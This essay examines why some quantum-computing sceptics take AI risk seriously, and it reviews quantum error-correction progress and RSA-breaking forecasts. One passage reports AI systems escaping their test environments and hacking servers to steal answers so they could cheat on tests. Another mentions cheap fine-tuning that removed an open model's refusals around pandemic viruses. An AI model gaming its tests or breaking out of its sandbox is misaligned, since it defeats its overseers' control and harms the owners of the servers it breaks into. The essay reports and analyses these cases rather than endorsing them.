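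Aaronson also argued against the orthogonality thesis, which many people who fear AI accept. It holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson replied that if this were true in practice, nobody could regard education as a way to make people better. He believed that education had improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and cited the abolition of slavery and the Second World War, in which the Allies attracted better scientists partly because they were the more moral side. He was also not convinced that a powerful AI would pursue a single goal, since it was hard to say even what ChatGPT's goal was.

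Aaronson's examples all involve people, who are born with some capacity for sympathy that education can widen. Nobody knows whether a machine that has read all of moral philosophy would be moved by any of it. Aaronson admitted that Yudkowsky could easily list thirty differences between the two cases, and claimed only that a brilliant paperclip-maker would be hard to produce, not impossible.

### Growing alarm

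In September 2025, two days after attacking HSBC's bond-trading announcement, Aaronson (2025) reported in *The QMA Singularity* that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs. He and Freek Witteveen, a quantum researcher in Amsterdam, had to show that the largest of a long list of numbers could not stay extremely close to 1 for long. GPT-5's first answer was wrong. Aaronson explained why, and after half an hour of such exchanges it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) for every number λ in the list. That sum becomes enormous whenever any of the numbers gets close to 1, and it was simple enough to analyse.

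He thought they would have found the step themselves within a week or two, and a commenter soon proposed a better one. But he would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it. His claim was modest, and he was able to check it. He made it in the same week that he rebutted an exaggerated claim about a quantum computer.

By then he was back in Texas, building a group to apply theoretical computer science to alignment. He told a workshop in October 2025 that progress in alignment had been "almost entirely empirical", with researchers trying things and seeing what works. He feared that methods found this way might fail when they mattered most, against a superintelligence.

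Aaronson's attitudes to quantum computing and AI contrast most sharply in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, a talk to students at MIT. He said that the application of quantum computers that excited him most was proving wrong everyone who had called the machines impossible. On AI, he said that many of his friends were terrified of where it would lead in 5, 10 or 20 years, and that they were "probably correct to be terrified". He thought a superintelligence might treat people as people had treated the dodo, or might answer the prayers that God had been slow to answer.

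In March 2026 he recalled that when Yudkowsky and others told him AI was the biggest issue facing the world, he used to reply that they read too much science fiction.

### The argument from signs

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* begins with what Aaronson says he and his colleagues would have told such people in 2006. They found it wildly implausible that an AI would take over the world without warning. If it was going to happen, there would be signs first, and the time to panic would be when those signs appeared. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals. AI would also solve major mathematical problems, even some of the Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

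He argues that all this had happened by September 2026, so anyone who held the sceptical view of 2006 and updates it honestly should be alarmed. He describes his own position as that view brought up to date, and writes it out as a scream of more than a hundred capital As. He also asks whether, if he had seen the past few weeks' news twenty years ago, he would have agreed that it looked like the start of an AI singularity. He says that he would have, and that he isn't allowed to change his answer now.

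He is especially impatient with people who deny that AI will ever do something, then, once it does, say that nobody had denied it and name a new feat that really would change their minds. He grants that talk of AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he writes that people are no longer being asked to believe in "arguments and extrapolations", only in the front-page news.

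Aaronson had reasoned about quantum computers in much the same way. In December 2025, readers wanted to know why he had once said that useful machines weren't imminent and now said that they might be. A friend of his restated the complaint as "A decade ago you said you were 35. Now you say you're 45." His opinion had changed because the hardware had improved. In August 2026 he compared the two fields again, saying that he was losing patience both with people who treated AI's benefits as hypothetical and with people who still denied quantum advantage.

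### Did sceptics name the signs in advance?

Aaronson reconstructs the sceptics' view from memory. He writes that many of them "would say things like" this but quotes nobody. His own long 2008 essay doesn't mention break-outs, Millennium Problems or any other sign that would change his mind.

The opinion Aaronson remembers was real and common, and others put something similar in writing. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023), a security expert, quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected a series of lesser nuisances before any truly hostile machine: first "arrogant unpleasant machines", then annoying ones, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones that were not quite as intelligent. Schneier concluded that people would see new security risks coming well before they arrived. In April 2025, Nielsen, a quantum computing theorist who now writes about AI risk, also treated the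 argument that smaller problems would come first and people would deal with them as a familiar sceptical reply.

But nobody agreed on what would count. Brooks's list is a joke with a serious point, and people could argue endlessly about whether a given machine was annoying or grumpy. Someone looking back from 2026 can also pick out the signs that came and forget the ones that did not. A sceptic in 2006 might equally have expected robots in every home first, and that still hasn't happened. Physicists who test quantum computers are strict about setting criteria in advance. Hangleiter, for instance, counts a quantum advantage only if the task was specified beforehand, and the signs would fail a rule like that.

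The mathematical sign is at least fairly definite. In September the evidence was an AI-assisted result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The result assumed an outside force acting on the fluid, and some mathematicians doubted that this version qualified as the Millennium Problem. That doubt no longer matters much, because in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem.

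The argument is therefore strong against people who remember saying they would worry once AI did these things, but it does not apply to those who doubted for other reasons. In 2024, for example, Hossenfelder already expected AI to outsmart people. Her doubts were about how fast robots could mine and move materials, and a solved equation gives her no reason to change her mind about that.

### Do the signs bear on danger?

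Solving a famous problem shows ability, which makes general AI look nearer but is very weak evidence of danger. More relevant evidence came in August 2026, when Aaronson noted that several AI systems had escaped from their testing environments and hacked into servers to steal data, just as people had once been ridiculed for predicting. But he also said that they had done it to cheat on their tests, "not for any strange goals of their own devising". Nobody had died, and no infrastructure had gone down. Five weeks later, he included the strange goals in his list of the old sceptics' signs and wrote that the prophecies had come true, although by his own August account the part about strange goals had not.

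It may be the least important part. The paperclip-maker in the standard story also gets its goal, a dull one, from its makers, and pursues it by means they never wanted. A model that breaks into someone else's server to get a better score does the same thing on a small scale. Whether such behavior would lead to catastrophe is uncertain. The break-outs are evidence that developers did not have full control of their systems in the summer of 2026, but stealing test answers is a long way from disempowering humanity, and developers can learn from small failures.

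Schneier and Aaronson mainly disagreed about whether people would learn in time. Schneier found early warnings reassuring because they give people a chance to respond. Aaronson saw the same warnings as a reason to panic, largely because AI's abilities were growing every month. Both could be right about the warnings and still disagree about how much time is left.

Aaronson's remark about front-page news therefore applies to AI's ability but not to its danger. Nobody has to extrapolate to believe that AI can prove theorems, but the claim that it could kill most people still depends on arguments. In September, Aaronson did not say whether he still rejected the orthogonality thesis, and he gave no new figure to replace his 2%. He conceded that Yudkowsky had identified the main challenge, but did not agree that it would end in extinction. He wrote that there was "still enormous uncertainty" about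 what the rest of our lives would look like.

### Strassler doubts the headlines and wants a ban

Matt Strassler, a particle physicist who works with colleagues at Harvard, is a useful comparison because he is much more critical of news coverage. In *So Much News, So Little Time* (31 October 2026), he wrote that media reports about AI in mathematics and physics were usually wrong in key details and almost always wildly overstated what the machines had done. That same week, reports had credited OpenAI with explaining why the strong nuclear force keeps certain particles locked together. According to Strassler, the company had claimed only to have proved that the theory of the force makes mathematical sense, which physicists already believed from experiments. He thought many of the AI-written papers were so long and hard to read that they were nearly useless.

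Physicists have been making this kind of correction to quantum headlines for years. Yet in the same post Strassler called the advances of the previous two months "historic and transformative" and expected them to speed up. He defined general AI as machines able to learn to do everything people can do, only faster, better and without tiring, and said it was a path to "slavery and death for a large fraction of humans". He wanted governments to ban its development and use immediately.

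A newspaper can exaggerate what an AI system has proved even if much more powerful systems are coming and would be dangerous, so these views are consistent. Strassler warned readers that much of the post was "half-baked opinion", written while things were moving too fast for him to be sure he was thinking clearly. The post mostly asserts the danger and leaves the full argument to a draft document that he invited readers to criticise.

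Strassler considers specialised machines somewhat less dangerous. He thinks a tool that does physics better than any person would be very useful, so long as it cannot also command a robot army or shut down the banks. But the systems producing the new mathematics are mostly general-purpose language models, which also write software and operate computers. A ban that spared the useful tools would have to allow some capabilities of a single product and prohibit others.

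The day before, Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes 4gravitons, had published a Halloween essay called *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*. He lists possible disasters, including hacked infrastructure, world-eating nanotechnology and a stock-market crash, and says they vary in plausibility. He doesn't say which he believes, so he should not be counted on either side of the argument about catastrophe. His subject is a more private disaster, in which civilisation carries on but mathematicians lose the work they had built their lives around.

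### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen has thought about the danger for longer, and his argument for taking it seriously does not depend on the events of 2026. He wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing with Isaac Chuang. He also wrote an early online book about neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, and in 2015 he took part in the meeting that founded OpenAI. He then stopped working on neural networks because he kept feeling that their long-run effects "might well be terrible".

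In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) says he set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought, but needed several months of reading and talking to people. By February 2026, he found it plausible that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*). He explicitly took no position on whether today's language models are close to superintelligence, so the long record of missed AI forecasts, which counts against people who name dates, does not weaken his argument.

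Nielsen accepts that humans could lose control of a superintelligence, which is what most people who fear it imagine, but he worries more about what it would discover. His opening example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert reacted. Excellent scientists had missed a deadly possibility in nature, and Nielsen asks how many more there are. He calls cheap, simple technologies that could end humanity "recipes for ruin", and he thinks it very likely that a superintelligence would find some.

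Nielsen thinks that making the AI itself well-behaved would not solve this problem. Knowledge of how a virus spreads can help a doctor deliver a gene therapy, or help a terrorist. A company can train its model to refuse the terrorist, but others can remove that training. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. He compares aligning a single AI to making matches that cannot start a dangerous fire. People have instead dealt with fire by changing the match's surroundings, through building codes, materials and alarms, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this.

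He even says that much alignment research makes things worse, because it makes AI products more pleasant and easier to sell, which brings powerful AI closer without improving the world's defenses.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) works through the objections and considers the best to be that people have always let inventors proceed and fixed problems as they arose. He agrees that this has usually worked, but doubts that institutions can keep up if AI speeds discovery enough. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off.

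The weak point in Nielsen's argument is that nobody has found a recipe for ruin, and he can't show that one exists. He says the graphs he uses to illustrate the danger are aids to intuition, not rigorous models, and that people's intuitions on the question depend heavily on what they have worked on. A superintelligence might also find defences as fast as it found weapons, though Nielsen points out that defending a whole society usually takes longer than attacking it. But he may have described the threat too narrowly. If people came to rely on AI systems to run factories, power grids and robots, those systems could do enormous harm by acting together, without discovering anything new.

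### Moving into alignment

Some researchers have changed jobs because of concern about AI's dangers. Paul Christiano worked on quantum computing theory with Aaronson before he moved to alignment about a decade ago, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. He did influential work on training models with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. In 2023 he defended that research against the charge that it had mainly accelerated AI. Nielsen calls the defence "thoughtful but unconvincing".

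Mike Winer now works at Christiano's centre. He trained in theoretical physics and was a postdoctoral researcher with Juan Maldacena, a leading string theorist, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Aaronson, Winer then got "AGI-pilled", slang for becoming convinced that general AI is coming, and decided to work on alignment full time. His MATS profile, *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)*, gives his background as statistical physics, the study of how many simple parts produce complicated behaviour. At the centre he looks for ways to predict what a small AI system will do by analysing its inner workings, and tests whether this works better than running the system without looking inside. This could matter for safety because someone who only runs a system may never see a rare, dangerous response.

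Steve Byrnes did something similar in 2021. He had been a physicist at Draper, a research laboratory near Boston, and now studies the safety of general AI, mostly through neuroscience and algorithms.

Aaronson has moved only halfway, and in December 2025 he explained why. He had become a professor because he wanted to understand reality, but suspected that this was "nowhere close to optimizing any values that I could defend" at such a dangerous time. The obvious alternative was to help AI go well, but he admitted he didn't know how.

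Some people in quantum theory take AI seriously but have not turned to safety. Lijie Chen, a former student of Aaronson's, has been giving open mathematical problems to OpenAI's models and announcing the solutions. One of those solutions settled a question that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) reported "a complicated mix of feelings" and said that the news affected him personally in a way that earlier announcements had not. He was reacting to the model's abilities, which is different from thinking that AI might kill people.

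### What a few names are worth

Aaronson, Strassler, Nielsen, Christiano, Winer and Byrnes are a small sample, and only Aaronson is well known for attacking quantum hype. They are also self-selected, since each chose to speak or change jobs. A physicist who looked into AI risk and found no reason for concern would probably have gone back to physics without writing an essay.

These critics did not all form their views independently. Christiano worked with Aaronson, and Winer is Aaronson's friend and works at the organisation Christiano founded. Nielsen and Byrnes are both at the Astera Institute, and Byrnes commented on a draft of Nielsen's 2026 essay. Nielsen also commented on Aaronson's 2008 post. If these people share a mistake, they may have got it from one another.

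These critics do at least show that someone can know quantum hype very well, or be sharply critical of AI headlines, and still think that general AI is dangerous. So fear of AI cannot be explained simply as the gullibility of people who have never seen a technology oversold. It would be unfair to contrast these critics with Ball and Orzel as if they had all judged the same evidence, because Ball and Orzel published their doubts in 2025, before the break-outs and most of the mathematical results.

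The other objection is that financial self-interest explains people's views on AI risk. Nielsen calls this "too glib", because many of the people worried about AI have passed up fortunes they could have made by building it. He has some authority on this, having turned down further involvement in OpenAI at the start. Aaronson's position is more complicated, because he worked for OpenAI for two years and his alignment group runs on a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In August 2026 he also attended a workshop at OpenAI about the future of mathematics.

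Commenters on his blog accused him of writing about AI's mathematical results only because he was a shameless shill for the AI companies. They called his public criticism of those companies a smokescreen and said he was also the companies' dupe. He answered in June 2026 that one friend after another was becoming a multimillionaire or even a billionaire from start-up shares, while he had "scrupulously abstained", mainly to protect his neutrality as a commentator. He added that the billionaires he knew were rarely called such names.

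That answer was good for about a month, until Aaronson announced his start-up investments. But the charge does not fit well with what he has said about danger. An investor in AI gains if readers believe the technology is powerful, and probably loses if they are frightened enough to want it stopped. Aaronson was also much calmer in 2023, when he worked for OpenAI, than in September 2026, about two years after he left. If his ties to the company ever affected his judgement of the risk, they may well have led him to understate it.

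## Whether the quantum record supports distrust of a hyped field

The argument that quantum hype is a reason to distrust claims about AI assumes that people who distrusted quantum computing were right. By December 2026 they had been right about products and profits, but several of their pessimistic predictions about hardware had failed.

### The hardware

Two-qubit operations worked about half the time in the late 1990s. By the end of 2025, they worked more than 99.9% of the time on several kinds of hardware, according to Aaronson. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10,000 two-qubit operations typically fail on Quantinuum's Helios, a 98-qubit machine built from electrically charged barium atoms.

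A few years ago, quantum computing seemed to be progressing too slowly to matter. *Special Session* (2023), a paper on noisy quantum computers, put physical error rates at 0.1% to 1%. It argued that even a demonstration of provable quantum advantage with no practical use would need rates a hundred times lower, which would take two or three more decades unless progress sped up sharply. Physical error rates have improved only a little since then, but the gain has come from error correction instead.

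An error-correcting quantum computer repeatedly checks groups of qubits for signs of a fault, without measuring the information they store. Enlarging the code reduces errors only if the physical qubits are good enough, and those in Google's 2024 logical qubit were. It used 101 physical qubits and made about 1,430 errors per million rounds of checking. Each step up in code size divided the error rate by 2.14 (*Quantum Technologies*, 2026).

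In October 2026 a Quantinuum team did much better on Helios. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports storing one logical qubit in 7, then 19, then 37 physical qubits, with almost as many helper qubits to check for errors. The errors per million rounds fell from 550 to 38 to 5. The last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million.

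Each step on Helios divided the error rate by about 12. If each machine's factor holds for larger codes, Google's chip would need nine more steps to cut its errors a thousandfold, and Helios would need three. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved, said in a Quantinuum press release (2026) that the logical qubit was nearly 100 times better than its physical parts. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* puts the previous record, on Google's Willow chip, at 772 errors per million.

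These numbers are for memory, but a computer must also perform operations on the information it stores. Lavasani and colleagues saw about 70 errors per million when they ran operations between two logical qubits using the 19-qubit code. Helios has too few qubits to repeat this test with the 37-qubit code. The test also used only Clifford operations, and an ordinary computer can easily simulate a program that uses nothing else. According to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the work an impressive advance but said it remained to be seen whether errors would stay low in more complex operations.

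A more recent news story, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026), makes a stronger claim. It reported on 3 December that a machine with 70 logical qubits had completed a task that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years. No supercomputer could check the answer in a reasonable time, so confidence in it depends on the error correction. The story is brief, and other groups have not had time to challenge the claim.

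### The falling cost of breaking RSA

Meanwhile, theorists have lowered their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025, Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* lowered the estimate to one million. Both estimates assume a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each linked only to its neighbours, a design close to what Google already builds.

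The estimates of 2026 are lower still, but they assume hardware that nobody has demonstrated at the necessary scale. The Pinnacle design uses codes that need fewer physical qubits but link distant ones. According to Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a larger, simpler machine would probably be easier to build. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) relies on atoms that the machine can move. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026), from the French company Alice & Bob, uses "cat" qubits, which rarely flip between 0 and 1 by accident.

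| Published | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Gidney and Ekerå |
| 2025 | 1 million | 1 week | Google |
| Early 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* |
| March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* |
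| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Pappalardo and colleagues |

The atomic design can shrink to about 10,000 qubits, the number that made headlines such as Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. But Samuel Jaques, a University of Waterloo cryptographer who keeps a public chart of the field, points out in *Landscape of Quantum Computing* that a machine that small would take 117 years.

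The cat-qubit figure assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between accidental flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If each qubit went only an hour between flips, the machine would need about 45,000 of them.

Jaques has seen low estimates before. One from 2021 needed only 13,436 qubits, provided that someone built a special quantum memory. He asks whether anyone has built the hardware that an estimate assumes, and for Pinnacle his answer is "maybe, sort of". A Chinese-led group ran a related code on a 32-qubit chip, but the logical qubits were worse than the physical ones. The chip's longest link was 6.5 millimetres, and by Jaques's rough scaling Pinnacle needs links of 35 millimetres.

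He is still "spooked", partly because of his own record of predictions. He once expected the estimates to stay roughly where they were, but they fell twentyfold. He then said he would be quite surprised to see an estimate of 100,000. Researchers reached that figure the following year, though only by assuming the kind of long-range links he doubted.

### Hagar and Aaronson on the noisy years

Between 2018 and 2026, companies also announced that noisy machines, without error correction, had outperformed ordinary computers. *The NISQ Trap* (Hagar, 2026), by a philosopher of science at Indiana University, argues that almost none of these claims held up. By Hagar's account, all but one of the flagship demonstrations had, within eighteen months, been reproduced on an ordinary computer, been shown to rely on structure an ordinary computer could exploit, or been covered by a theorem about that type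 of experiment.

Hagar thinks this had to happen. Noise gradually erases the effect of a quantum computer's earlier operations, so only the last few layers of a long calculation affect the measured averages. A noisy machine must therefore run either a short calculation or one with a lot of mathematical structure, and ordinary computers are good at simulating both. He cites IBM experiments on a chain of magnets whose equations the physicist Hans Bethe solved in 1931. He compares quantum advantage on noisy hardware to a perpetual motion machine that impresses everyone until "a theorist notices it is plugged into the wall", and says only fault tolerance can overcome the problem.

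But only the first of his three fates means that an ordinary computer has done the job. In LaRose's earlier count of eleven advantage claims, ordinary computers had beaten only two outright by the end of 2024. Even Hagar's opening example is a partial success for the quantum machine, which simulated electrons on a grid. A classical method later matched the easy case, in which the electrons don't interact. When they do, that method would need about 10²⁵ samples, and Hagar accepts that the experiment remains beyond exact classical simulation.

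Aaronson replied about a week later. He dismissed the paper as "purely polemical", but thought its thesis was common enough to need an answer. He maintained that, about two years earlier, random circuit sampling had clearly passed what classical computers can easily simulate. Google's 2019 experiment scored about 0.002, where a perfect machine would score 1. Aaronson described the score of Quantinuum's newer experiments, with roughly 100 qubits, as "of order 1", meaning that much of the signal survives the noise. A classical simulation would therefore have to be far more accurate to match them.

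Nobody can directly check such samples, so Aaronson also named experiments whose results are single measurable quantities, which another machine could confirm. One is Google's Quantum Echoes of October 2025, which measured how a disturbance spreads through 65 qubits. It is also Hagar's one exception, although he has doubts about it because Google could check its values exactly only up to 40 qubits. Aaronson's other candidates are simulations of the two-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified picture of electrons that hop between sites and repel one another. Hagar opens his paper with one of these simulations.

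Aaronson objected that the theorem Hagar used against random circuit sampling gives a classical method whose running time grows extremely fast as the circuit gets deeper. Hagar replied in the comments that this described an intermediate step. The main theorem removes the dependence on depth if correlations in the noisy output fade quickly enough, and numerical tests support that assumption. Aaronson thought the method became fast only once noise had destroyed nearly all the signal, and these experiments plainly still had a signal. Hagar disputed that explanation, but he agreed that nobody had reproduced the experiments' samples and that it was an open question whether the method could handle the actual experiments.

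Aaronson has the better case about what ordinary computers have done so far, because proving a theorem about how difficulty grows with size is not the same as simulating a particular 100-qubit experiment. Hagar has a good point about proof, because at the sizes that matter, researchers infer the quality of the samples from smaller tests and noise models.

Aaronson and Hagar also agree that noisy machines cannot keep their advantage as they grow, that fault tolerance is the real goal, and that nothing learned so far rules it out. Aaronson called their remaining disagreement, about how impressed to be by current experiments, less important. They differ more on the burden of proof. Aaronson thinks it would be shocking if large quantum computers proved impossible. Hagar declines to bet either way because fault tolerance depends on errors being nearly independent. He wants engineers to measure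 this independence over long periods instead of assuming it.

Lavasani and colleagues later found that, in their runs on Helios, the error checks correlated only with checks in the same or adjacent rounds, as the theory requires. But each run lasted just 20 rounds, and Hagar wants to know about correlations that persist much longer.

### Commercial use

Neither man claims that quantum computers make enough money to justify their cost. In the same discussion Aaronson wrote that "commercial usefulness simply isn't there yet at all", and that the field looked like a colossal waste if its commercial value was compared with the money spent on it. He added that early aviation and early computing had looked the same. A commenter called Vladimir, who described himself as a former computational physicist, replied that the first airline to make an unsubsidised profit did so in 1936, more than thirty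 years after the Wright brothers flew.

Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase had run two well-known quantum algorithms on error-corrected qubits. The largest trial of one of them used 12 logical qubits, and the researchers said they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation. Twelve perfect qubits have only 4,096 amplitudes, which a laptop can easily handle. Jaques estimates that an ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer with fewer than about 40 logical qubits. He also warns of a possible "dead zone" above that size, in which quantum computers are too big to simulate but too small to be useful.

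Chemistry may be a less certain application of quantum computing than its supporters suggest. Vladimir pointed out that chemists usually want a molecule's lowest energy, and that a quantum computer finds it efficiently only if given a good enough starting guess. If ordinary methods already give a very good guess, the exact answer may not change much. It would help a company choose between catalysts only if it showed that a catalyst ordinary methods had dismissed was worth testing. Aaronson answered that chemists he trusts are somewhere between cautiously and very excited, partly because they also care about how fast reactions happen.

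Scientific use is only slightly further along. Aaronson believes quantum computers now give the best available estimates for the Fermi–Hubbard model in some cases. Vladimir had ChatGPT look for later papers on the two-dimensional model, and it found 38, none of which cited the two main quantum experiments. Nine months is a short time and a chatbot's search may miss papers, but physicists don't seem to have been quick to use the results.

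The next large test is due by 2028. Two executive orders in June 2026 committed the US Department of Energy to deploying a fault-tolerant, "scientifically relevant" quantum computer by then. Hagar reports the targets as 150 to 250 logical qubits and 100,000 of the harder operations, with one error in 100 million. At that rate, a full run would fail about once in a thousand attempts. The easier logical operations on Helios had an error rate about 7,000 times the target. Jay Sau, a Maryland physicist, could not name a scientific question that the 2028 machine would answer without a breakthrough in the quality of its parts. Pranav Gokhale of the quantum company Infleqtion expects 100 logical qubits to be enough for an advantage on models of magnetism and superconductivity.

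### How the forecasts did

*Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) extrapolated trends in qubit numbers and error rates to show how much progress would have to outpace those trends for the media's aggressive predictions to come true. The model gave a 90% chance that a proof of concept for fault tolerance would arrive between early 2026 and early 2033, with a middle estimate of early 2030. For breaking RSA-2048, the range was 2039 to 2058, with a middle estimate of 2050. Sevilla and Riedel described their assumptions as generally optimistic.

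Whether the first forecast has already failed depends on the definition. Sevilla and Riedel described the milestone as a demonstration of proof-of-concept error correction. Google's 2024 logical qubit outlived its parts, so in that sense the milestone came at a time to which the model gave less than a 5% chance. But the model itself used a much stricter measure, a "generalized logical qubit" with only one error in 10¹⁸ operations. For a two-qubit error rate p, the number of physical qubits needed to make one is:

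[4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]²

At Helios's error rate of 0.0008, the formula gives about 3,270 physical qubits for one generalized logical qubit. Helios has 98, or 3% of that number. The formula assumes a different code from the one Quantinuum used, but by this measure the forecast is still unresolved.

The RSA forecast has a more serious problem, which is that Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the hardware but kept the algorithm fixed. They assumed that an attacker would need about 4,100 of these logical qubits, or roughly 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%. Five years later Google estimated one million physical qubits, and Pappalardo and colleagues now use 1,433 logical qubits. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein warned of this mistake in a 2023 talk. In a post recalling that talk, Bernstein (2026) forecasts a 50% chance of a public machine breaking RSA-2048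 by 2032, or a secret one by 2029. Those dates have not arrived either. Jaques reports that Gidney puts the chance of serious quantum attacks by 2030 at around 10%, and says his own estimate is probably a little lower.

Company plans have erred in the other direction. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) worked out what several firms' roadmaps implied. If QuEra kept to its roadmap, a quantum computer would beat ordinary computers at some search problem in 2025 and at some factoring problem in 2026, and would break RSA-2048 in 2028. The paper called the roadmaps overly optimistic. As 2026 ends, no quantum computer is close to beating ordinary ones at factoring.

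The forecast that cost investors the most was an offhand remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who told financial analysts in January 2025 that useful quantum computers were plausibly still twenty years away. Shares in IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave fell by 40% or more. The fall is weak evidence about the technology, because the prices had just shot up for no clear reason. Ronald de Wolf noted in a comment on Aaronson's post *Above my pay grade* that Rigetti's share price had risen nearly twentyfold in two months.

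Aaronson thought Huang's estimate of twenty years might well be correct, but he could not rule out commercially useful simulations within ten. Less than two years have passed, so Huang may yet be right. The error-correction results since then make the shorter estimate easier to believe, but they don't add to the list of uses. Aaronson insisted on treating the date and the uses as separate questions. He told people to sell if they had invested because they thought quantum computers would soon transform finance or AI, but he saw little reason to prefer Huang's guess about the date to anyone else's.

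He also said he had become wary of dismissing early dates because he still felt "burned" by having trusted the sober experts who said AI would take generations. The people he had written off as "hype-addled crazies" had simply plotted the growth of computing power, guessed when it would match the brain, and come much closer to the truth.

### The real-to-hype scale and the factoring test

Claims about quantum computing deserve different levels of trust. Error correction works, and noisy quantum machines have probably beaten ordinary computers at some artificial tasks. But nobody makes money from the answers, and no evidence supports the promises about finance. Someone who rates the whole field "half hype" will doubt error correction too much and the promises about finance too little.

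Aaronson compares himself to a man whose neighbours ask him every week for twenty years about the latest wolf sighting. Each time he says he believes in wolves but sees no sign of one near the town. Then one evening he points to a wolf on the hill, and the same people accuse him of crying wolf. They remember only whether he sounded for or against wolves, and miss that he had been reporting what he saw.

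Some doubters judge progress by the largest number that a quantum computer has factored with Shor's algorithm, which is still usually given as 15. Aaronson says this is like dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a tiny nuclear explosion, or GPT in 2020 because it could not do primary-school arithmetic.

The way errors accumulate supports Jaques's view. If each step of a calculation fails five times in a million, about 61% of runs with 100,000 steps finish without an error. A run of a billion steps, roughly what RSA-2048 requires, would essentially never finish without one. With one failure in a trillion, 99.9% of the billion-step runs would succeed. The factoring record could stay flat through most of the improvement between those two error rates, then jump. Jaques therefore thinks anyone who waits for factoring milestones before changing their encryption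 will be too late. By the time a quantum computer can properly factor even 35, he says, its builders will have solved almost all the problems on his list.

The doubters also have a fair complaint. A factoring test that stays at 15 until the machine is nearly finished is useless, but being told to trust the experts about what is happening inside the machine doesn't help either. One commenter on Aaronson's blog said it took two PhDs to interpret the current results, and that experts who had them still disagreed.

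Better public tests exist. Jaques suggests watching for a logical qubit that lasts longer than a second. Pappalardo and colleagues propose breaking an old, weak form of Diffie–Hellman encryption with 512-bit numbers, which they estimate would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. This would use every component of a full attack on RSA, whereas factoring a small number lets a team skip some of them. It would not prove a quantum advantage, because ordinary computers can already break this encryption.

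### What exaggeration is evidence of

Suppose someone gives a claim about a new technology a 30% chance of being true, then learns that the companies selling it exaggerate. How far that chance should fall depends on how often companies exaggerate when such claims are true, compared with when they are false. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that of 1,000 such claims, 300 are true and 700 are false. If companies exaggerate in 90% of the true cases and 95% of the false ones, exaggeration accompanies 270 true claims and 665 false ones. The chance that a claim accompanied by exaggeration is true is then 270 out of 935, or about 29%. This is only slightly below the original 30%, because companies exaggerate almost as often when a claim is true as when it is false.

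Now suppose companies exaggerate in only 30% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones. Then 90 true claims and 630 false ones are exaggerated, and the chance that an exaggerated claim is true falls to 90 out of 720, or 12.5%. Here exaggeration is a real warning, because companies with something good to sell mostly describe it accurately.

The first case fits quantum computing as a field better. Google overstated how long its 2019 task would take a supercomputer, and five years later it made a logical qubit that lasted longer than the physical qubits it was built from. Microsoft announced topological qubits that other physicists doubted, but it also worked with Quantinuum on some of the better error-correction experiments of 2024. Companies need money whether or not their machines work, and progress in a field attracts more investors for them to impress.

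The second case may fit individual companies. In December 2025 Aaronson divided the industry into firms that were trying to solve the real technical problems and firms that had optimised for stock-market listings and stories for small investors, with almost no overlap. If he is right, a firm's exaggeration is good evidence against that firm's promises but little evidence about other laboratories. The division isn't perfectly clean, because IonQ, his main example of the second group, owns Oxford Ionics, whose hardware he listed among the most impressive of the year.

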